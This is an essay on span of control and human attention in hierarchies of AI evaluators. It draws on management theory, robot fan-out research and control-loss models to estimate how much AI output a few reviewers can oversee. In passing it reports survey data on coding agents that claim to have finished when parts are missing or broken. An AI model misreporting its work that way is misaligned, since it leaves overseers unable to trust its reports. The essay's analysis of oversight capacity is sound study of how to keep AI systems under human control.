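# Span of control and the limits of human attention at the top of AI evaluation hierarchies

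## Span of control, attention and hierarchies of AI evaluators

Span of control is the number of subordinates whom one manager supervises directly. For an organisation of a given size, narrower spans mean more managers and more levels of hierarchy. Armies had rules of thumb about span of control long before management became a subject of study. The British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that the average brain can effectively handle between three and six others, and he advised groups of three near the top of an organisation and groups of six near the bottom.

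The term "span of control" has recently entered writing about AI because models now do work, and judge each other's work, in quantities that no human staff could read. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply it directly, and want to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee before becoming tired and making too many mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the legal difficulty that AI agents act faster and in greater volume than the person legally responsible for them can follow. The older literature on managers is a good place to start, partly because its best-known number rests on so little evidence.

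### Graicunas's count

The usual reason for keeping spans of control narrow is that attention is limited. Graicunas (1937), a management consultant in Paris, made the classic attempt to express this limit mathematically in *Relationship in Organization*, first published in 1933. He began with what psychologists then called the span of attention. Most people who hear a string of digits can repeat about six of them, and he assumed other mental work had a similar limit.

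Graicunas argued that managers undercount the relationships they have to attend to. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He thinks of this as two relationships, but Graicunas counts six. Dick behaves differently when Harry is in the room, and Harry when Dick is, which adds two. When Dick and Harry have to work together in Tom's absence, Tom must also reckon with what each thinks of the other, which adds two more.

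For n subordinates, the count is the sum of n direct relationships, one with each person; n(n − 1) cross relationships, one for each subordinate's dealings with each colleague; and n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, one for each member of every possible group of two or more subordinates. The total is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
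| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

Almost all the growth comes from the group column, which more than doubles with each new person. Adding a fifth subordinate gives a manager one more worker but raises the number of relationships from 44 to 100. Graicunas concluded that nobody should supervise more than five people directly, and that four was probably better.

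The arithmetic is correct, but it supports the conclusion much less than it seems to. It counts every relationship that could exist, whether or not it comes up in a working week, and gives each one the same weight, because Graicunas had no way to compare them and thought the most inclusive count was the safest. His minimum version, which counts each pair and each group only once, also grows steeply, giving 21, 41 and 78 for four, five and six subordinates. Most awkwardly, he assumed that a supervisor can manage at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships. Those are the figures for exactly four subordinates, so the limit he presented as a finding was already in his assumptions. Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*, goes through the same formulas and concludes that the right number of subordinates is a judgment call.

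Graicunas made one exception, which is more useful for AI than his formula. Where subordinates do routine work that is independent of their colleagues' work, most of the cross and group relationships disappear, and one person can supervise more people. His example was the general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War, who had six direct subordinates, three of whom led brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

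### Simon's two arguments

Herbert Simon criticised the principle in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946). He argued that principles in the literature on administration work like proverbs, in that nearly every one has an equally plausible counterpart that recommends the opposite. "Keep the span of control narrow" conflicts with "keep the number of levels low", because narrowing the span in an organisation of fixed size adds levels.

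Simon illustrated this with two proposals for a small health department. In the first, all eleven employees report to the health officer, who is overwhelmed by detail, so the proposal is to appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse between him and the staff. In the second, those two posts already exist, approvals take too long, and well-trained people spend their days on overhead, so the proposal is to abolish the posts and have nine people report directly to the officer. Each proposal is convincing on its own, and the theory gave no way to choose between them.

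In Simon's account, narrow spans create red tape, because two people who need to settle something must take it up to the first superior they share and wait for the answer to come down. Wide spans weaken control over each subordinate. There ought to be a best span somewhere in between, but Simon complained that advocates had proposed three, five and even eleven subordinates without explaining how they chose the number. This is slightly unfair to Graicunas, who did show his reasoning, though its crucial step was arguably a guess.

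Economists later tried to calculate the best span. Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, modelled a hierarchy that minimises the sum of its wage bill and the cost of slow decisions. They found that spans should generally widen towards the bottom, as Hamilton had advised from experience. Besides slowing decisions, extra levels cause control loss, because instructions and reports lose something each time someone passes them on. The economist Oliver Williamson built a well-known model of this loss.

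Simon returned to the subject in 1971 with *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. He argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Most of the cost of a message therefore falls on the reader, and the cost of a newspaper should include the hours spent reading it.

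Simon drew a rule for designers from this. A new computer or department saves attention for the rest of the organisation only if it takes in more of what others used to read than it puts out. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) collects passages from the same volume, including Simon's account of a Foreign Office that broke this rule. Its teletypes fell behind whenever world events picked up, so the office replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently nobody had asked whether the officials, up to the minister, could read the extra output.

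An AI evaluator can fail in the same way. If it reads every output of a system and sends a person a score and a paragraph of reasons for each, that person may have nearly as much to read as before.

### How an AI evaluation hierarchy works

An AI evaluator is a model that judges another model's work, for example by scoring it, flagging it or comparing two versions. Researchers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "judge" for cases that call for interpretation. An ordinary program can check the arithmetic of a dose, but deciding whether a consultation note captured what mattered, such as a drug the patient stopped taking because of side effects, requires interpreting the evidence against clinical criteria. A judgment here means an evaluator's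 verdict on one piece of work.

A hierarchy of AI evaluators starts with a model that does some work, such as answering a question, writing a note or carrying out a task on a computer. A second model receives the task, the finished work and a set of criteria, and returns a verdict. A third model may then check the second. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this arrangement, in which the checking model receives everything the first evaluator had, plus that evaluator's verdict, and then confirms, corrects or throws out the verdict. Each level of evaluators between the work and the people is a layer. The people at the top write the criteria, label examples for the evaluators to imitate, look at some of the cases and are responsible for the result.

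*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, contains a small working hierarchy of AI evaluators. In the study, 42 models attempted a set of 233 tasks, for 9,218 runs in all. Ordinary programs scored whatever had a checkable answer, and one fixed model scored open-ended work against a human-specified rubric for each task. Simple rules then picked out suspicious scores, such as credit for an empty output or for a run with a required file missing. Those cases went up to a model from a different family, a step called escalation, along with the full record of the run and the first evaluator's reasons. The upper model found 143 scores that the evidence did not support and set them to zero.

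The upper model could confirm or cancel a score, but it received only cases where the first evaluator had given credit. Good work that the first evaluator had wrongly marked down therefore stayed marked down, and no later step would have revealed the error.

### Recursive reward modelling

The idea of stacking evaluators under a person predates today's language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) presented an early and influential version, recursive reward modelling, as a research direction for DeepMind and others. It builds on reward models, which learn from a user's feedback what the user wants and then supply the reward signal that trains an agent. This works as long as the user can tell good results from bad, which is often not possible when the result is a corporate network or a long stretch of machine code.

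Their solution was to have earlier agents help the user evaluate later ones. The user trains a first agent, A1, with ordinary feedback on a task the user can judge without help. A1 then helps the user evaluate a second agent, A2, by summarising its work, checking details or taking on parts of the problem. A2 helps evaluate A3, and so on. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read every novel. With helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, the user can give useful feedback in much less time. The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production, so that each helper has a simpler job than the agent it helps evaluate.

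Leike and colleagues compared this to a company in which each manager evaluates only their own direct reports, all the way up to a chief executive. They noted that the agents might even be copies of one another. They acknowledged that with each level the user does a smaller share of the evaluating, and each piece of human feedback has to guide more machine work. They also warned that if the user leaves out some aspect of the task when dividing up an evaluation, the next agent may push that aspect in any direction.

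They left open whether mistakes at one level grow at the next or die out. The answer may depend partly on the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies a related chain, in which trusted models oversee stronger models that then become the trusted overseers of the next. At one fixed gap in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight ranged from 9.4 per cent to 51.7 per cent across four test games.

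In recursive reward modelling, a method for training agents proposed in 2018, a person still gives the feedback at every stage, with help. In the hierarchies that companies run today, most verdicts take effect without a person looking at the case, so people have handed over considerably more than that proposal described.

### Why a model's fan-out is nearly unlimited and a person's is not

Fan-out is the number of outputs, agents or lower evaluators that one overseer, whether a person or a model, handles. Robotics researchers use the word for the number of robots one operator can run, and have an equation for it. An AI evaluator's fan-out can be very large, because an operator can start a thousand copies of the same model and give each a different case. The copies do not interact, so Graicunas's exception applies in full. There are no cross or group relationships, and the load grows only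 in proportion to the number of cases. The copies also work at the same time, so more cases need not take longer.

Price does little to limit the number. Liu and colleagues list what commercial models cost per task on their benchmark, and the averages for text tasks run from about half a cent to 65 cents. Each task is an entire job, often with many steps. A verdict should normally cost less, because it mostly requires reading the record of a job once.

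Every copy of a model has the same blind spots, so a thousand copied evaluators may provide no more independent judgment than one, a problem Graicunas had no reason to consider. Using a different model family for the upper layer, as Liu and colleagues did, should help, but Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that evaluators from different families may still make the same errors.

A person's maximum fan-out is much lower, because a person handles cases one at a time and has to understand each before judging it. In a 1971 reply to Simon, the political scientist Karl Deutsch broke attention down into a series of operations, which Caulfield lists as noticing what deserves a look, keeping track of it, working out what it resembles, choosing a response, carrying it out, and learning from what happened. A reviewer who skips most of these has only glanced at the case. Review time, the minutes a person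 needs to judge one case properly, has to include time to understand its context.

Hiring more people helps only in proportion to their number, and they will not all judge alike. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, working from the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

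In a traditional firm, managers at every level are short of attention. In an AI hierarchy, the lower layers have plenty, and the shortage is concentrated among the few people at the top. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes supervision as a matter of allocation, since a person with one agent might follow it in detail, while a person with hundreds has to choose which of them to look at. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when the volume exceeds what people can review, and warns that it can set in unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets through.

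### A million judgments and ten reviewers

Suppose a company's AI evaluators make one million judgments a day on the output of its AI service, and ten human reviewers oversee the evaluators. The scale is realistic. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention a single vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week.

The ten reviewers can take the cases that evaluators escalate to them, or carry out a random audit, which means reviewing cases picked by chance, whether or not an evaluator flagged them. They can also work on the evaluators themselves, by rewriting criteria or labelling new examples. The system's coverage is the share of the million judgments that a person looks at. The company can increase the number of judgments by paying for more computing, but to add reviewers it has to find people who know the work, train them, and check that they agree with the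 ten it already has.

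## Working out how many judgments a person can review

Each of the ten reviewers in the example has perhaps five usable hours a day. Meetings, training and breaks take up the rest, and people who review for longer tend to miss more as the session goes on. If a case takes ten minutes to judge properly, one reviewer gets through 30 cases a day and all ten get through 300. Out of a million judgments, that is 0.03 per cent, or about one in 3,333.

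The share of judgments that people can review equals the number of reviewers times the usable minutes each one has, divided by the minutes each review takes and by the total number of judgments. The table changes one of these quantities at a time.

| Case | Reviews a day | Coverage | One judgment in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, ten minutes, one million judgments | 300 | 0.03% | 3,333 |
| Review time falls to 5 minutes | 600 | 0.06% | 1,667 |
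| Review time rises to 30 minutes | 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Staff rises to 100 reviewers | 3,000 | 0.3% | 333 |
| Volume rises to 10 million judgments | 300 | 0.003% | 33,333 |
| Volume falls to 100,000 judgments | 300 | 0.3% | 333 |

Coverage rises only in proportion to the number of reviewers or the speed of each review, so no single adjustment gets people close to seeing most of the work. Reviewing one judgment in a hundred would take 333 reviewers, or ten reviewers who finished each case in 18 seconds. Reviewing all of them would take more than 33,000 people. Coverage also tends to fall over time because volume is easier to raise than headcount. At ten million judgments a day, the company would need a hundred reviewers just to stay at 0.03 per cent.

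### Finding the review time

A company knows its headcount and volume, and can get usable hours from a timesheet. Review time is the figure it is most likely to guess, and the guess is usually too low.

Reading speed sets a minimum time for each judgment. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers who run several AI agents at once, cites an average speed of about 238 words a minute for adults reading English non-fiction, and roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single task given to Anthropic's model Claude. Reading that record once takes over 13 minutes, before the reviewer has decided anything. Ten minutes is therefore generous for a short answer to a customer but too little for the full record of an agent's task. Code is even harder to keep up with, because agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute and people read 20 to 40.

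Reviewing work also takes more effort than reading it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 59 per cent rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 57 per cent said the same of dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete. Half of all respondents both agreed that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Reviewers may well say that AI has made their work lighter, but that answer doesn't show how long a careful review takes.

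It is better to time the reviews. One workable method is to draw a random sample of real cases and have experienced people judge each one with all its context and no time limit. Other reviewers then judge the same cases under progressively tighter limits. The review time is the shortest limit at which their verdicts still match the unhurried ones. The average review time matters more than the time for a typical case, because one case that takes an hour uses as much time as six ordinary ones. The research on robots shows why the test should also run for a whole working day at the intended workload.

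### Garicano's formula

The coverage sum treats every judgment as equally in need of review. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model of the firm in which supervisors see only the problems that their subordinates cannot solve. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) presents the model in its simplest form.

Each worker meets one problem per unit of time. Some problems are more common than others, but all take the same effort to learn, so workers learn the common ones and pass the rest up. Each problem passed up takes a share h of the supervisor's time, even if the supervisor doesn't know the answer. If workers fail to solve a share p of their problems, then n workers send up n × p problems, which take h × n × p of the supervisor's time. This share cannot exceed 1, so the widest possible span is 1/(h × p).

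Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this arrangement "management by exception". Suppose supervisors knew how to solve some common problems and workers knew how to solve an equal number of rarer ones. If the two groups swapped this knowledge, learning costs and output would stay the same, but workers would refer fewer questions to supervisors. An efficient firm therefore always leaves the rare problems to those at the top.

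In the running example, each judgment counts as one worker's problem for the day. A reviewer handles 30 cases a day, so h is one thirtieth. If the evaluators escalate 0.03 per cent of their judgments, the span is 30/0.0003, or 100,000 judgments per person, and ten people can oversee the whole million. This reverses the coverage calculation by starting from the escalation rate and finding how much work one person can oversee. It also shows that the number of reviewers limits how often evaluators can escalate. If they escalate 1 per cent, they send up 10,000 cases a day, but ten reviewers can handle only 300. The span shrinks to 3,000 judgments per person, and the company needs 334 reviewers. At 0.1 per cent, it still needs 34.

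A span of 100,000 requires each reviewer to spend all 30 daily slots on escalated cases. If each reviewer keeps ten of those slots for a random audit, the span drops to about 67,000, and ten reviewers can no longer cover the million unless the evaluators escalate a smaller share of cases.

AI evaluators fit Garicano's model badly because his workers know when they have not solved a problem, even if they may not know who has the answer. An evaluator can return a confident wrong verdict and escalate nothing, so the mistake is never counted in p, the share of judgments escalated. The calculated span can therefore rise without any improvement in the evaluators. If the company raises the threshold for escalation until only 30 cases in a million reach a person, the span becomes a million judgments per reviewer. A span calculated this way is only worth quoting alongside an estimate of the errors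 the evaluators miss.

The model also holds h fixed, but better evaluators resolve the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note a similar pattern among human staff, where more skilled workers ask harder questions and need more knowledgeable managers. Suppose an improved evaluator halves the escalation rate to 0.015 per cent, but the cases it still escalates take 15 minutes each. A reviewer can then handle 20 a day, and the span rises to about 133,000, not the 200,000 the formula gives with h fixed.

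Economists have begun to put AI into this model. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) adds AI that can acquire tacit knowledge, which earlier automation could not. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the firm also reconsiders how much its workers should know once automation takes over part of their work. Over much of the range the paper considers, the best span narrows as automation grows, then widens. An improvement in the tools may therefore not let a supervisor take on more.

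### One operator and many robots

Garicano's formula suits finished pieces of work that arrive in a queue. An AI agent that runs for hours and needs repeated attention is more like a robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) proposed that the number of robots one person can control is activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after an instruction before it stalls or receives another. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the robot each time.

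A car makes progress only while someone steers it, so the two times are about equal and nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can look after many of them.

Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts. The operator looks over all the robots and chooses which one needs attention, recalls what that robot was doing and what had gone wrong, works out a solution, and gives the command. In their experience, giving the command took up little of the total when there were several robots. The same probably holds for a person supervising AI agents, who can type the next instruction in seconds but needs minutes to remember what the agent was supposed to be doing.

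As a person supervises more robots, the team gets more done until the person's attention is fully used. Output then plateaus, and may fall if the extra robots still need attention. Output can also plateau while the operator has attention to spare, because the task has no useful work for more robots. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation, as when sending three robots after one target is no faster than sending one.

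Most interaction time is spent in the operator's head, so it cannot be timed directly. Olsen and Wood instead gave people far more robots than they could use and measured fan-out as the average number active. They divided activity time by fan-out to get what they called interaction effort. If the equation is right, interaction effort should depend only on the controls, not on how clever the robots are.

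They tested this with simulated robots searching a maze for targets. Some of the first volunteers collected their payment without trying very hard, which spoiled the data. So the researchers held races, with eight people in a room and cash prizes in every trial, and measured fan-out rose sharply. Each player had 18 robots and ten targets to find. "Simple" robots drove straight at a goal and stopped at any obstacle, "bounce" robots glanced off obstacles, and "plan" robots could see a short way ahead and choose a route. Obstacles filled 35 per cent of the maze in the first race and 22 per cent in the second.

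| Obstacles | Robot | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Plan | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Fan-out rose with the robots' ability and with the ease of the maze, while interaction effort did not change significantly in either race, as the equation implies. A third race used a smaller screen, so players had to scroll. Interaction effort rose by 25 to 46 per cent, and fan-out for the plan robots fell by about a fifth, from 5.11 to 3.97. This is encouraging for people who build review tools, because a better screen should restore the lost capacity.

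In the fourth race, Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed, because a slower robot takes longer to get into trouble. For the bounce robots, interaction effort was 2.53 at the fastest speed, when players kept 1.62 robots going, and 3.51 at the slowest, when they kept 4.44 going. Each robot took more effort when there were more of them, which Olsen and Wood attributed to monitoring and switching. This is a weakness in the equation, because its divisor grows with the number of robots it is used to calculate. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, make the same point about an earlier version of the equation, and add that a person can remember the situations of only a limited number of robots at once.

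### Spans that people have measured

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formulas against measured performance. Twelve people each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute missions to fetch objects from a maze, which destroyed any robot still inside at the end. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots. Participants lost clearly more robots with teams of six or eight than with teams of two or four, so the best team size was between four and six.

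Four published methods of predicting how many robots one operator can manage all failed to do so consistently. Two of them, including the version that divides neglect time (the time a robot can go without attention) by interaction time and adds one, gave higher estimates when operators were measured with more robots. This happened because operators with two robots gave them more attention than they needed and interrupted their independent running, while operators with eight left them alone for longer. Operators also became worse at picking the robot that most needed help as the number of robots grew. A company that times its reviewers when they have little work and uses the result to calculate how much they can handle will have the same problem.

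In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo cite cases ranging from two or three operators for a single robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots, with the higher numbers depending on how much the robots do for themselves. Their own experiment suggests that the maximum is a poor target. People searching for bombs with a partner controlled 2.19 robots each, against 3.47 for people working alone, and the difference in bombs found per person was not statistically significant. In a harder version that added mines, people with partners reported less mental effort and answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander. The groups were small, with eight lone operators in the bombs-only version, so the experiment could have missed a real loss. Still, a reviewer with spare capacity can give an unusual case more attention, a benefit that the coverage calculation leaves out.

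Measured spans of control for AI agents are lower than advertising suggests. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft Research, most of whom ran two to four coding sessions at a time, with three the most common number. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who sent small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud, which fits Graicunas's exception for routine, independent work. One developer who ran five or six at a time described being "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

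Long and colleagues then built a planning and monitoring tool and tested it with 16 developers. Throughput on short tasks rose by 63 per cent, and the peak number of agents each person supervised rose by one on average. The developers did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The tool seems to have made it easier to know which agent needed attention, but left judging the agent's work about as hard as before.

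### Why the older formulas overestimate

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, trace the over-optimism to neglect time. The usual measure confuses how long a robot can manage by itself with how long the human thinks it can, so they separate the two. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, the potential fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it the more the person misjudges that ability. A supervisor who checks too early wastes attention, and one who checks too late leaves a stuck robot idle. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) found the same advantage in a different test setting.

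*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extended the work over three experiments and included schemes in which the operator commands robots in groups. Operators need group control to handle large numbers of robots, but they then see less of each robot and have less power to direct it. A reviewer who relies on an AI evaluator's summary of a hundred cases probably faces a similar trade-off.

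*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, examined maximum team size mathematically and in simulation, and found it always equal to or higher than the fan-out estimate. The result depended on the scheduling rule and on how much interaction times varied. This need not conflict with Crandall and Cummings's finding, because a simulated operator follows the scheduling rule, while their real operators chose the wrong robot more often as the number of robots grew. If that explains the difference, some of the lost capacity is recoverable, and software that picks a reviewer's next case may be more useful than software that displays every case.

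### An agent that works for two hours

Suppose an AI agent works alone for two hours, then a person needs ten minutes to review the result and restart it. The equation gives 120/10, so one person can supervise 12 agents. (The older neglect-time version gives 13, because the agent waits during its review.) This assumes that the person reviews without pause, that agents never finish at the same moment, and that agents stop when the person does. An agent that runs day and night needs 12 reviews every 24 hours, so a person who can do 30 reviews a day can supervise two and a half such agents.

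If the agent improves until it can work for eight hours at a stretch, the equation gives 48 agents per person with ten-minute reviews. But eight hours of work leaves about four times as much to check as two hours did. If review time grows in proportion, to 40 minutes, the answer is 12 again, and if it only doubles, the answer is 24. A reviewer who keeps to ten minutes can still supervise 48 agents, but only by checking about a quarter of the share of each agent's work that they checked before.

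A person supervising 48 agents also has 48 situations to keep track of, and 58 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* already found tracking changes across files, sessions or agents very or extremely demanding. Longer jobs need fuller instructions too. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that could run for a long time on commands in formal logic, but pointed out that writing them could take more attention than the robot saved.

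Lack of trust also lowers the fan-out. In the same survey, 41 per cent said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A supervisor who has had this experience will check an eight-hour agent every two hours, which brings the fan-out back to 12 however capable the agent is. Evidence of the agent's reliability would raise the fan-out without any change to the agent if the supervisor is being too cautious, but if the caution is justified, the fan-out should stay at 12.

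### A breaking point in nursing homes

All these formulas treat capacity as filling up smoothly, but oversight might instead hold up well until a group reaches a certain size and then deteriorate quickly. *Too Big to Monitor?* (Tchuente, 2025) looked for such a threshold among American nursing homes. In its model, a regulator can monitor homes locally, which is cheap, or centrally, which costs more but accounts for how homes affect one another. Central monitoring is better once a group exceeds a certain size.

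The federal agency that inspects nursing homes keeps a list of persistently poor performers, the Special Focus Facilities. Tchuente treated a place on the list as a sign that monitoring had failed. He counted the listed homes in each chain and fitted a line with one bend relating that count to the logarithm of the chain's size. A computer search over a range of positions put the best-fitting bend at about 34 homes, and the count rose more steeply above that. He did the same for counties and reported a bend at about seven homes, though the logarithm he gives, 2.20, corresponds to nine.

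Other evidence was mixed. Above the bend, a home's rating was more closely correlated with the ratings of other homes in its chain. The number of faults inspectors found grew more between inspections in large counties, but the estimate for large chains was too imprecise to show whether the same was true of them. Homes in large chains differed less from one another than homes in small chains did, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

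The threshold is less certain than the statistics suggest. If every home had the same small chance of being on the list, a chain of 60 would have twice as many listed homes as a chain of 30. Plotted against the logarithm of chain size, the number of listed homes would curve upwards, and a bent line fits a curve better than a straight one. Some bend would therefore appear even if monitoring worked equally well at every size. Tchuente ran checks on measures that should show no threshold, such as the share of non-profit homes in a county, and found only weak and unstable bends. But shares do not grow with group size as counts do, so those checks do not address this problem.

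The number 34 should not be applied to AI evaluators, but the search for a bend is worth copying, with cases per day in place of the count. A company could have its reviewers work at 20, 30, 40 and 60 cases a day for a few weeks each, and record what share of their verdicts a second, unhurried reader overturns. If that share stays flat and then starts to climb, the reviewers' real capacity is the daily caseload where the climb begins, even if the ten-minute calculation gave a higher number.

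## Deciding how many layers to put between the work and the people

Ten reviewers can read about 300 cases a day, but the evaluators produce a million judgments, so the million must be reduced to about 300 before it reaches the reviewers. The obvious plan is to copy a company's organisation chart. If one overseer handles s outputs, N outputs need N/s overseers, who need N/s² overseers above them, and so on until one remains. The number of layers is log N / log s, rounded up, counting the person at the top as the last layer.

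Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* puts the span of control in most real organisations between 4 and 10. At that span, a million outputs need between six and ten layers. A wider span removes most of those layers.

| Fan-out (s) | Layers, up to one person at the top | AI layers below ten reviewers who read 300 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
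| 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |

The last column is lower because ten reviewers can handle 300 reports between them, so the evaluators don't have to condense everything into one report. With a fan-out of 3,334, a single AI layer would be enough.

The formula suits managers better than AI evaluators because it treats s as a fixed limit on what one overseer can handle. An operator who needs more first-layer evaluators can start more copies, and an ordinary program can then sort a million scores and pick out 300 in one pass. Fan-out is limited only when one model has to read many verdicts together, for example to summarise them or to notice that fifty customers have the same complaint. At 100 words a verdict, a fan-out of 1,000 means reading 100,000 words at once. Volume alone rarely justifies more than one or two AI layers, so a design with eight needs another reason for them.

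### Williamson's model of control loss

Extra layers do harm mainly by losing some of what they should pass on. Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that every layer does this, and that the losses add up until they stop a firm from growing.

Williamson's evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage or redraw a picture one after another, each working only from the version before. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote his account of the results. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and by the eighteenth copy a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. The participants were often satisfied that they had kept everything important. Williamson also cited the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that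 the people who run large, authoritarian organisations may end up "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

The model represents this with one number, α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. A firm with n levels, counting the production workers as the lowest, has n − 1 handoffs, so a fraction α^(n−1) of the top manager's intentions reaches the bottom. If every manager supervises s people, the firm has s^(n−1) production workers, but they produce only (αs)^(n−1) units. Each new level multiplies the wage bill by roughly s but output by only αs, so wages eventually exceed revenue.

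Suppose a worker's output would sell for three times the worker's wage if nothing were lost between levels, each manager has five subordinates, and pay rises by a factor of 1.6 from one level to the next. If α, which measures how well each manager's wishes get through, is 0.9, the most profitable firm has seven levels and 15,625 production workers, and an eighth level would turn its profit into a loss. Lowering α to 0.8 shrinks the most profitable firm to three levels and 25 production workers.

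In an AI evaluation hierarchy, α has to cover both the people's criteria going down through the layers and the reports of what the service did coming back up. The table shows how much gets through.

| Share each step keeps (α) | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 74% | 66% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 53% | 43% |
| 81% | 66% | 53% | 28% | 19% |

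If each step preserves 95 per cent of what it receives, the eight layers that a fan-out of 7 requires keep 66 per cent, and the two layers that a fan-out of 1,000 requires keep 90 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does the same calculation for chains of AI agents that delegate to one another, where a loss of 3 per cent a step comes to 14.1 per cent after five agents and 26.3 per cent after ten. It discusses, as a remedy, giving each agent no wider authority than the one before it, which limits the damage a misunderstanding can do but does not remove the misunderstanding.

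The comparison between two layers and eight assumes that α stays the same when the fan-out widens, but for human managers it doesn't. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe the trade-off with a hundred workers, who need three levels if each boss manages ten people and four if each manages five. Bosses with five people have more time for each, so they probably lose less at each handoff, but there is one more handoff.

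In Williamson's extended model, α falls steeply as the span s widens, following α = e^(−ks²) (Mookherjee, 2009, *Incentives in Hierarchies*). If only fidelity mattered, the best span under this formula would be two, however large the organisation. The best span is higher only because managers have to be paid. A designer who believed the formula and paid very little for each evaluator would build a tall, thin hierarchy.

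It probably doesn't describe AI evaluators, since each copy gives its case the same attention whether ten or ten thousand other copies are running. But α could still be lower in a hierarchy with few layers, either because one model has to digest a thousand verdicts at once or because all the copies in a single wide layer share the same errors. As the last row of the table shows, two steps keep as much as eight steps at 95 per cent only if each keeps at least 81 per cent. A designer choosing between two steps and eight therefore needs only a rough measurement of α, unless it is close to 81 per cent.

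### Whether losses multiply

In 1980, Marris and Mueller argued that errors grow linearly with the length of the chain rather than multiplying. They also thought that effective monitoring could reduce errors along the way, so that a firm could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original, and that if each handoff garbles a constant percentage, that percentage can only apply to what was still correct, so the surviving shares multiply. If 90 per cent of the instructions reach the boss intact and 95 per cent of those reach the worker intact, 85.5 per cent survive.

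Whether a later layer can correct an earlier layer's mistake matters much more than whether losses add or multiply. A loss of 5 per cent a step leaves 60 per cent after eight steps if the losses add and 66 per cent if they multiply. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's argument is well supported where each person has only the previous version to work from, as Bartlett's volunteers did. An AI evaluator that checks another evaluator usually has the original work as well, and can consult it.

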